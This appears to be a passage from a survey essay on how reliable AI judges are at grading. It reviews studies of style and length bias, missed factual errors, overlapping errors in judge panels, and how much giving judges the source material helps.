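The human marks may not show the same link because they contain more random variation, which hides weak correlations. Suppose that a feature correlates at 0.15 with the true quality of an essay. A marker that measured quality perfectly would show that same correlation, but an examiner who correlates at 0.5 with colleagues would show only about 0.15 × √0.5 = 0.11. With 608 essays and 33 features to test, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.13 to count as significant. The feature would therefore be significant for the first marker but not the second, although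 neither marker rewards the feature itself.

The models are far from perfect measures of quality, but they gave nearly the same marks when they marked an essay again, and averaging the marks from three models reduces the noise further. The AI mark had the stronger correlation on 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Met and 27 at Cambridge, but on only 14 at Nottingham. Testing whether style itself changes a mark requires changing an essay's style while keeping its content the same.

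### Changing the style and keeping the content

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked AI judges for an overall verdict on models' answers and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. These correlations don't prove that style decided the overall verdict, since a model that writes well is often better in other ways too.

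In their second experiment, they changed an important fact in each of one model's answers, for example by turning "always" into "never". This cut the model's score by 13%. When they instead had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in a sarcastic, irritating tone without changing any facts, the score fell by 96%. The change in tone was a larger edit, since it affected every sentence rather than just one. Still, most people who ask a factual question would presumably prefer a rude correct answer to a polite wrong one.

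Soumik (2026), another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested layout alone by pairing plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges chose markdown far more often than prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, choosing markdown 76 percentage points more often than prose, while GPT-4o's gap was 10 points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, and the four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the difference from the most extreme judges is too large to be due to chance.

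SciStyleBench, from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, applies the same idea to research proposals. The researchers took ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding words, confidence or grand claims about the future. Others changed the substance by removing the support for an idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful detail. The researchers then measured three things:

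- how far the score moves, on average, between a plain paraphrase and a version in another style (lower is better);
- how often an idea with stronger substance gets a higher score than a weaker version;
- how often a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one in impressive language.

The general-purpose judges had these results when they saw only the idea, with no background literature:

| Judge | Score change from style | Stronger idea scored higher | Plain strong idea beat impressive weak one |
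| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

The judges differed widely, and the smallest model was best at recognising substance. Equal scores count as failures in the last two columns, so Qwen3.5-27B's 51% may reflect frequent ties rather than guessing. The first column ignores direction, so it can't show by itself that impressive writing scored higher. Style changed clarity scores the most, which may be partly fair, since a wordy proposal can be less clear. Feasibility scores changed the next most, which is harder to defend, because describing an experiment more confidently doesn't make it easier to carry out.

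Two people checked 240 of the style-only rewrites and found that 92.5% kept the original's substance and 89.7% kept its quality, so a few of the score changes may be correct. None of the judges was a leading model of 2026, so SciStyleBench is better evidence that this problem exists than of how bad it is in the best judges.

Small changes in score can matter when only a few proposals get funding. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas and compared the rankings before and after a change of style. On average, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty changed.

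### The Polish procurement exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI judge with the committee that examines candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Three models wrote a judgment in a fictional case. GPT-4o graded the judgments using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. Candidates need 50 out of 100 points to pass.

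| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave all three judgments 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, having found some provisions that were misapplied and some that don't exist. GPT-4o gave each judgment 28. The two graders were much closer on language, where GPT-4o gave each judgment 8 out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3.

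Polished writing can't fully explain the high scores, because GPT-4o gave an 85 to Bielik's text, which the committee called so brief that it was incomprehensible. GPT-4o seems to have given high scores to anything that looked roughly like a judgment, without checking the law, even though it had been given the correct analysis. The study covers only three texts and one grader from 2024, so it can't show how a current model would do.

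Karp and colleagues report that the judgments also looked legally valid to the committee of Polish experts until it read them more closely. This is consistent with *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* and *JudgmentBench*, which found that assertiveness and length affect human graders. The experts did eventually find the errors, but a crowd worker with two minutes per answer might not have.

### Four possible explanations

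The Polish exam suggests that a judge may be unable to check the content, or may not try. That would also help explain why the OpRaise marks bunched in the middle, since a judge that can't tell how good an argument is has little reason to give it a mark as low as 45 or as high as 80.

A judge that can't check an answer can still see its length, vocabulary and layout, which are usually reasonable clues to its quality. Soumik cut some thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. If judges use style as a substitute for checking, style should matter less once they have something to check against. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports this. Judges that had an exam's official answers and points scheme showed no length bias, and small judges gave the same scores as expensive ones. Without the points scheme,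 scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer.

That may be why the universities' full rubrics didn't improve any of the OpRaise models, and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. A psychology rubric describes the qualities of a First, but the judge can't use it to check whether a particular claim about memory is true.

Training may explain which styles a judge scores highly. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that has learned from human choices how to score answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which reward models learned to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help.

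Training on people's choices could also turn a slight preference into a strong one. If people prefer markdown 57% of the time, a judge that always picks the answer people are more likely to prefer will choose markdown in every pair where nothing else differs. This explanation fits the large differences between models from different companies, but the evidence for it is indirect. A proper test would train the same model on different sets of preferences and compare the resulting judges.

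A good impression on one criterion may also raise an answer's scores on others. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that AI judges tend to give similar scores on every criterion even when an answer is weaker on some. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compared AI judges with human raters who had used the same scoring scheme. None of the AI judges showed a stronger halo effect than the worse human rater.

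The halo effect therefore probably doesn't explain why judges would be more prone to this than people. Most likely, judges rely on style when they can't check the content, and their training determines which style they reward.

### Has length bias disappeared?

The 21-judge study from June 2026 seems to contradict much of this. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between each judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and the difference in length between the two answers, and found it was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller problem, but warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring it.

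Soumik tested five judges, all of them among the 21, on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. The last column shows the share of verdicts for the padded answer minus the share for the short one.

| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Net preference for padding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
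| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on each preference is up to 0.28, so only the first two are clearly different from zero. Those two judges strongly favored padding, and the MT-Bench correlation does not show this.

Even an unbiased judge's choices would probably correlate with answer length, because people's choices probably do. Suppose that people chose the longer answer in 60% of comparisons, perhaps because it was often more complete. A judge that matched them 85% of the time, with disagreements unrelated to length, would choose the longer answer in 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57% of comparisons. To choose it only 50% of the time, the judge would have to prefer the shorter answer in five out of six disagreements, which is a strong bias against length.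 So a correlation of zero shows an absence of bias only if the human votes don't correlate with length either. We don't know how strongly they do on MT-Bench, but Chen and colleagues could predict many of the votes from surface form alone, so it would be surprising if there were no correlation.

The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to length would still show a correlation above 0.011 or below −0.011 about six times in ten by chance. The judges saw the same answers and often agreed, so their results would vary together to some extent, but 21 values this close to zero would still be unlikely.

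One possible cause is a mistake in the calculation. The judges saw each pair in both orders. If the program reversed the verdict for the second order but not the difference in length, the two results would nearly cancel out, however biased the judge was. This is only a guess, but readers could check it against the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release. Until then, the result is weak evidence that length bias has gone. A better measure would compare how often judges and people choose the longer answer on the same pairs.

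### Taking length out of the win rate

Benchmarks that rank models by how often they win can correct for length afterwards. The usual method is a regression that estimates how much of a model's success goes with length and then subtracts that part. In a simple version, the probability p that model i beats model j follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + βd

Here, s is a model's quality score, as in the formula for position bias. The length term d is 1 if i's answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and β is the effect of length. Real systems use the actual difference in length. The corrected win rate is p when d = 0, the model's expected win rate if both answers were equally long.

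Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. A's answer is longer on 80 of them, and A wins 60 of those. A also wins 10 of the 20 where its answer is shorter, so its raw win rate is 70%.

| | A's win rate | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's answer longer | 75% | 1.10 | sA − sB + β = 1.10 |
| A's answer shorter | 50% | 0 | sA − sB − β = 0 |

Solving the two equations gives sA − sB = 0.55 and β = 0.55. With d = 0, model A's win rate against B is 63%, so A still looks better, but its lead over 50% is about a third smaller.

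According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, a 2024 correction of this kind made it harder to raise a score by padding and brought the results closer to Chatbot Arena's rankings. The closer match is only modest support for the correction, since Arena voters may like long answers too.

The regression can't distinguish padding from useful content. If A's longer answers won because they included a warning about a drug's side effects, the correction takes away credit that A deserved. This problem could be common, since *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an analysis that attributes longer answers' wins mainly to the extra information they contain. Corrections for headings and bullet points have the same weakness, because a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow. The regression also doesn't change individual verdicts, so it doesn't help someone who uses the judge to pick one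 answer.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove the length signal from reward models and tested them on school maths. One model from the Allen Institute for AI was biased against wordy answers. It preferred a wordy correct answer to a wrong one 56.2% of the time before the change and 75.5% afterwards. For an older model, DeBERTa, the same figure fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. DeBERTa had never done better than chance when the correct answer was short, so it had probably been choosing by length rather than by checking the maths.

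### Separate scores and style warnings

Another approach is to ask for a separate score on each criterion, ideally in separate requests so that the judge doesn't see its earlier scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time for this reason. Separate scores also show where a judge differs from people. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that models often mark grammar and conventions more harshly than people do, which a single overall mark could hide.

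Scoring each criterion separately doesn't reliably make the final mark more accurate. In the OpRaise tests, it helped Gemini, but Claude did better when it chose a band first and then a mark within it, and the method made little difference to GPT-5.4. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o scored separate criteria in a single request and still gave 28 points for the use of non-existent law. Using a separate request for each criterion won't help a judge that can't check the criterion in the first place.

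Scoring criteria separately can also hide how an error in one affects another. A legal argument that rests on a nonexistent provision is a bad argument, but a judge that scores its logic in isolation may miss this. Adding up the scores can let good marks for structure and language make up for a fatal error. The Polish exam prevents this by failing any judgment with a cardinal error, whatever its total score, and the committee would have disqualified all three models on that ground.

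The simplest option is to warn the judge about style. Ji and colleagues told their judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, but this hardly helped. Across the four general-purpose judges and all three background settings, strong ideas in plain language beat weak ones in impressive language 57% of the time with the warning and 55% without it.

They then had a strong model describe the style of each proposal and gave the description to the judges. The share rose to 85%, but the average score change from style alone also rose, from 0.57 to 1.00, probably because the judges overcorrected. Descriptions from a small model that the researchers trained for this task worked better, with a share of 90% and an average score change of 0.50.

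A judge can also show low sensitivity to style because it doesn't distinguish between proposals at all. The scores from OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, changed by only 0.08 when it saw a fixed set of background literature. In the same test, it never gave the stronger idea a higher score.

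## Which factual errors do judges miss?

A judge can have high overall agreement with expert labels and still miss factual errors. If 5% of answers contain an error, a judge that passes every answer is 95% accurate. A judge that catches 60% of the errors but wrongly fails 5% of the good answers is only about 93% accurate (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.95), so ranking by accuracy would place it below the judge that catches no errors.

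Missed errors therefore need a separate count, and sorting them by cause helps. The examples below about dosage, depression and sertraline come from *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Cause | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The judge doesn't know the fact | A wrong molecular formula for lenacapavir, a recent HIV drug |
| A number, name or date is slightly off | 1887 instead of 1987, or a dose 100 times too high |
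| The claim goes further than its evidence | A study of severe, treatment-resistant depression becomes proof that a drug works for depression in general |
| The statement used to be true | An answer names the 1981 specification of TCP, a basic internet protocol, as the current one, although a new one replaced it in 2022 |
| Something important is missing | Advice about starting sertraline, an antidepressant, leaves out when to get urgent help |

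An AI judge may miss a wrong date because it never learned the right one, or because it learned the date but didn't check the answer against it. A judge without access to the source also can't detect some errors, such as a figure copied wrongly from a company report.

### Planted errors

Researchers usually measure misses by planting one error in a good answer and having the judge grade both versions. If the score doesn't fall, the judge has missed the error. The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, so style can't explain much of a difference in score. The test also needs some edits that leave the answer correct, because a judge whose scores vary at random will sometimes give the incorrect version a lower score by chance.

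Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, ran a large early test of this kind. GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote the original answers and most of the altered ones, and students checked the alterations. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contained an error from one of 22 categories and 516 were harmless rewrites. GPT-4-Turbo then graded the answers, and missed these shares of the factual errors:

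| Planted error | Score only | Explanation and score | With a rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar but wrong fact (magnetism for electricity) | 56% | 51% | 64% |
| Wrong name (London for Poland) | 67% | 51% | 67% |
| Extra false fact | 65% | 56% | 74% |
| Wrong number (1887 for 1987) | 70% | 59% | 77% |
| Fact turned into its opposite | 57% | 46% | 65% |
| Important fact removed | 94% | 64% | 99% |
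| All factual errors | 67% | 54% | 73% |

Asking for an explanation seems to help, but with that prompt GPT-4-Turbo also changed its score on 29% of the harmless rewrites, compared with 4% when it had a rubric, so some of the extra errors it caught were probably luck. The rubric may have done badly partly because its scale ran only from 1 to 3, and an error had to be serious enough to lower the score by a whole point. A scale from 1 to 5 did slightly better.

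GPT-4-Turbo was much better at catching calculation errors, missing only 19% of the planted ones with the score-only prompt. A judge can redo a sum from the text it is given, but the answer often contains nothing to show that 1887 should be 1987.

When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the original answer as a reference, it missed only 11% of the factual errors. The improvement comes partly from the scoring, which counted an error as missed only if the altered answer got full marks. GPT-4-Turbo also did not give full marks to 37% of the harmless rewrites. Meta's Llama 3 70B missed only 1% of the factual errors, but it did not give full marks to 87% of the harmless rewrites.

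### Newer judges and the errors they still miss

Newer judges do much better when they see the right and wrong versions side by side. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had GPT-4o expand known correct answers into short explanations, then write versions with an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omission. Most judges chose the better answer more than 90% of the time on most measures. Similarly, judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) caught 93% to 97% of the fallacies inserted into good answers.

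Omissions were harder to spot. On 245 difficult items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 89.7%, but chose correctly on only 59.2% of the omissions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5% overall and 70.5% on omissions. This set included only items that at least one judge had got wrong, which lowers the scores. But on another difficult set, chosen without looking at the judges' mistakes, the two judges best at spotting omissions were among the bottom three of the seven overall. Omissions may be harder to spot because an answer can leave something out without saying anything false, so a judge that looks mainly for false statements has no reason to mark it down.

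Side-by-side comparison also makes the task easier, because the judge can see where the answers differ. A judge that screens a product's output usually sees one answer at a time. Farrow and colleagues tested this harder case on three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers, and another model inserted one error into each, chosen from 13 types. A judge then scored the two versions separately using the benchmark's rubric.

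On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the altered version. On HealthBench, the original beat the altered version 59.9% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance. The original won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. In one example, an answer with a dose 100 times too high scored about the same as the safe version.

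Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target, were dangerous, but the rubrics were especially poor at catching these errors.

The rubrics seem to be more at fault than the judges. If a rubric asks whether the answer recommends paracetamol but doesn't mention the dose, a judge can mark every criterion correctly and still miss an overdose. Ties remained the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro or Z.ai's GLM 5.2 did the grading. In a separate experiment with more specific rubrics, removing the criteria that checked particular facts raised ties on the hardest cases from 3.6% to 39%.

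Adding a criterion for each type of error helped with some types. With these criteria, the judge caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged many real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The researchers also tried searching for evidence on each claim, using 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. This caught about 78% of the planted errors, but also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked how many of those flagged claims were real errors.

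### Facts the judge doesn't know

A judge that doesn't know a fact can miss errors about it and reject true statements. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* by asking four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, chemistry questions that databases can answer. Together, the models got none of the formulas wrong for well-known compounds, but 58% wrong for the most recent ones.

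The researchers then compared four ways of finding the errors:

- A program looked up each claim in chemical databases.
- A leading language model judged the claims without any tools.
- A consistency check took eight answers to the same question and flagged the claim if no answer appeared in more than a quarter of them.
- A semantic entropy check grouped the eight answers by meaning and flagged the claim if they were widely spread.

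The table shows what share of the wrong claims each method flagged (its recall), with its precision in brackets.

| Method | Molecular formula | Formation energy | Crystal symmetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database program | 92% (51%) | 31% (55%) | 69% (20%) |
| Judge without tools | 71% (86%) | 53% (53%) | 38% (67%) |
| Consistency check | 85% (40%) | 67% (36%) | 17% (17%) |
| Semantic entropy | 93% (31%) | 57% (51%) | 20% (27%) |

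Formation energy is the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. The figures for crystal symmetry are very uncertain because the models made only 16 errors of that kind.

Most of the formulas the judge flagged were wrong, but it missed 29% of the errors. The models gave 98 wrong formulas. At these rates, the judge would catch about 70 and wrongly flag about 11 correct formulas. The database program would catch about 90 but wrongly flag about 87. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with the work of investigating a false alarm.

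The program did worst on formation energies because it often couldn't pick out the value from the model's text. It can also compare numbers that measure different things. Early in the project it flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values that the program had compared with theoretical values in the database.

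The consistency check caught 86% of the errors on rare compounds because the models' answers varied a lot across the eight samples. It would miss a false formula that a model repeated every time. But answers can also vary when the first one is right. In a later experiment, the check flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct formation energies. It also doesn't supply the right value, so someone still has to look that up.

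Having the models check their own work made little difference. They wrote questions about their claims, answered them separately and then revised their original answers. This cut errors in formulas only from 21.7% to 18.8%. More reasoning had helped o3-mini on JudgeBench, where a judge could often work out the answer, but it helps much less when the model never learned the fact.

### Overclaims and outdated statements

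An overclaim is easy to miss because it is on the right topic and may differ from the truth by only a few words. In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdict. Current judges may do better, but the cheaper ones still miss many overclaims. On the overclaims in the difficult set from Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 90.8% of the time and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.4%.

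An outdated statement can match its source and still be wrong. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied this using internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents. They took 48 cases where a new document had replaced an old one, wrote answers that cited the old document after its replacement, and asked judges to find the error.

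The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but not the sentences announcing the replacement. In some runs they also received an entry from a record showing which documents were still in force. When the record was complete, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, about the same as a program that only looked up the record.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught:

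| Judge | No record | Record said "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record was incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. This is a realistic problem because official records often lag behind changes. "No replacement recorded" accurately described the record but hardly helped. The warning helped much more, but it brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of 48 documents that a later one had amended but not replaced, compared with none when the record came without it. The warning probably made the judges disregard the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

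The required reply format was part of the problem, at least for Gemini. When the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors. The other three judges rarely or never used the option. The test covers only one type of document, and 24 errors are too few to rank the judges reliably.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge flagged that a newer document had replaced the cited one. Their test also included three types of correct answer: one citing the new document, one citing the old document on a date before its replacement, and one citing an old document that a later one had amended but not replaced.

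These correct answers expose judges that rely on a shortcut, such as rejecting every citation of an old document without looking at the dates. Such a judge would score 100% on a test containing only outdated citations and citations of the new document. It would get both of the other types wrong, so it would score only 50% on an equal mix of all four. In an early version of the study, Qwen 2.5 32B behaved much like this, rejecting almost every citation of an old document regardless of the date.

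A judge that complains often will get credit for some errors it didn't notice. Suppose it notices 30% of errors but also makes unrelated complaints about 40% of all answers. It will appear to catch 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the errors, almost twice as many as it noticed. Claude complained at about this rate when it saw both documents but no record. It objected to 19 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the new document, though never because it thought the document was outdated. The researchers suspect that the wording of the question prompted some of these complaints. For the outdated citations, counting every complaint would have raised Claude's catches only from 37 to 38, so accidental catches barely affected this study.

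A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so Li and colleagues checked whether the explanation for each correct choice identified the relevant difference. On the difficult set, it did so 83.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The remaining choices weren't necessarily guesses, because some judges may notice an error and explain it badly. But an explanation that misses the error won't help anyone fix the answer, just as GPT-4's explanation for choosing $295 would have misled someone who wanted the right total.

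*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a way to test whether a judge checks the steps of a maths solution. The researchers changed one number in the middle of a solution but left the final answer correct. A judge that checks only the final answer has no reason to reject the solution, so a rejection suggests that the judge examined the steps.

### What a panel of judges can fix

A common remedy for unreliable judges is to let several of them vote. If three judges each make an error on a fraction e of the items, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is

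3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three judges each had an error rate of 20% and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong on 10.4% of items. With five judges, this would fall to 5.8%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because judges often make the same mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured this overlap using Decider, a Perplexity model that returns probabilities without writing an explanation. The researchers took 84 of its most confident errors and compared them with the verdicts of three cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the same items. The three models' median verdict matched Decider's wrong answer on 73 of the 84 items.

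Some repetition would occur by chance, especially if all the judges tend to be harsh. To account for this, the researchers measured how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The average was 47.9%. Putting e = 0.479 into the formula gives 46.9%, so if the judges' errors were independent, a majority would have repeated Decider's answer about 39 times, but it did so 73 times. The true prediction is somewhat higher because many verdicts were levels on a scale, and the median of three levels can match the wrong answer even if only one judge chose it. But the individual verdicts show the same pattern, and 86.5% of them repeated the error. For JEV, the commercial judge, the median repeated the error on 82 of 84 items, compared with about 42 predicted by the formula.

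Most of these items concerned quality, such as whether a reply was engaging, and the human raters had often disagreed too, so the judges' answers may have been reasonable even when they differed from the label. But doctors had labelled 12 of the HealthBench items that Decider got wrong unanimously, so disagreement among raters can't explain the results on those. The other judges repeated Decider's error in 44.4% of their verdicts on these 12 items, a smaller overlap but still well above the 24.8% expected by chance.

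How much a panel helps therefore depends on how many errors the judges share. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of items, three quarters of those errors are on items that every judge gets wrong, and the rest are independent. A vote among three judges would lower the error rate only from 20% to 15.8%, and adding more judges could not bring it below 15%. A panel can remove random errors and errors specific to one model, but it can't correct an error that occurs because every member lacks the relevant fact. In the rubric study, no panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

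When given the incomplete record in the study by Shah and colleagues, Gemma caught none of the 24 errors and Gemini caught one. A panel that required at least three of the four judges to agree would therefore have caught at most one error. Without the record, the same panel would have caught at least 15.

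## What must a judge be shown to catch factual errors?

Someone asked an AI system what it usually costs to build a second storey onto a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say, but the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed a judge the reply three times without the passages, and it found nothing wrong each time. Given the passages, the judge caught the error and pointed to the price range.

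The reply is fluent and cautious, and it would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost. A smarter judge could not have done much better from the reply alone, because whether the reply is correct depends on the passages.

### With and without the source

Kumar and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, news summaries, translation and arithmetic. In each comparison they kept the judge, the prompt and the scoring the same and changed only the material the judge saw. On two of the datasets they compared three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

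The clearest result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. When the three judges saw only the claim, their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7%, little better than guessing. When they also saw the document, it was 77.5% to 79.5%. The worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by about 19 points. Judges given the same information differed by only about two points, which is within the margin of error.

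Showing the judge the source often helps by reducing false alarms. On a set of news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones.

On RAGTruth, the dataset with the house-extension reply, the benefit of showing the judge the source depends on what counts as catching an error. When a small language model decided whether the judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked, the source raised the share of errors caught from 65% to 91%. When a program counted any overlap between the marked error and the judge's quotes as a catch, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that its quotes almost always overlapped a marked error. The 1,100 claims are better evidence because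 each has a simple label, so nobody has to match complaints to errors.

Showing the judge the source didn't always help. It raised balanced accuracy by only about one point on summaries of long documents. On two sets of translations from English, it reduced the share of errors the judge found by 7 to 11 points.

All three researchers work for the company Hosho, and they recorded their predictions in a private repository before running most of the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met the bar they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the precise predictions from their theory failed, but the basic contrast between judges with and without the source held up. On a new task, the direction of that effect is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

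### How much of the source a judge needs

A source can run to hundreds of pages, so it matters whether a judge needs all of it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers from RAGTruth by giving the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source.

| Material shown | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
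| Closest sentences only | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Whole source with numbered sentences, and a citation required for each error | About 92% | 2.88 |

Showing the judge only the closest sentences kept nearly all the benefit for finding errors but led to slightly more false alarms. Removing those sentences and keeping the other 89% of the source nearly tripled the false alarms. Requiring citations is an improvement that takes little effort, and it gives a person a place to start when checking a complaint.

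The judge raised more false alarms with the wrong source than with no source. Given passages from a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. It also found more of the errors than it did without a source (76% instead of 61%), but only by luck, because the passages were unrelated to the answer. Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the right source was among them. Adding up to ten of them reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

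### When the source can't settle the question

In those experiments, the source usually contained the evidence that the judge needed. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, studied a case where it usually didn't. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells, and a program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of real devices. A small model, Qwen3-14B, answered every question with six different set-ups, most of which retrieved passages from papers. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded them all three times, with different material each time:

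| Material shown | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer and permitted margin | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The retrieved passages made almost no difference. Balanced accuracy was about 79% with or without them. Many of the questions called for something like a median over hundreds of papers, which nobody could check from eight passages. Even on questions about a single paper, Claude accepted 30% of the wrong answers with the passages and 35% without them. A paper may report the efficiency of a dozen devices, and an excerpt may not show which was best.

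With the correct answer in hand, the judge mostly had to compare two numbers, so its near-perfect score is not very impressive. The task still wasn't trivial, since Qwen3-14B reached a kappa of only 0.673 when it graded with the same information.

With the retrieved material, Claude accepted about 320 wrong answers and rejected about 310 right ones. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, it marked 20.8% of the answers correct, almost exactly the true figure. A team that compared only these percentages would have thought the judge was excellent.

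One of the six set-ups let the model query the database directly. Claude accepted 46.6% of this set-up's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer, and 26.0% when it also saw the queries and their results. The queries exposed mistakes such as computing a mean when the question asked for a median. Seeing how a system reached its answer can therefore help a judge catch errors.

### Acting on the judge's advice

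A judge's complaints matter more when another model acts on them. Some systems have a judge list an answer's faults, and the model that wrote the answer then revises it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions containing requirements that a program could check, such as length limits and required keywords. After one revision, the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the responses met:

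| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None, original responses | 84% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| The checking program's list of failures | 90% |

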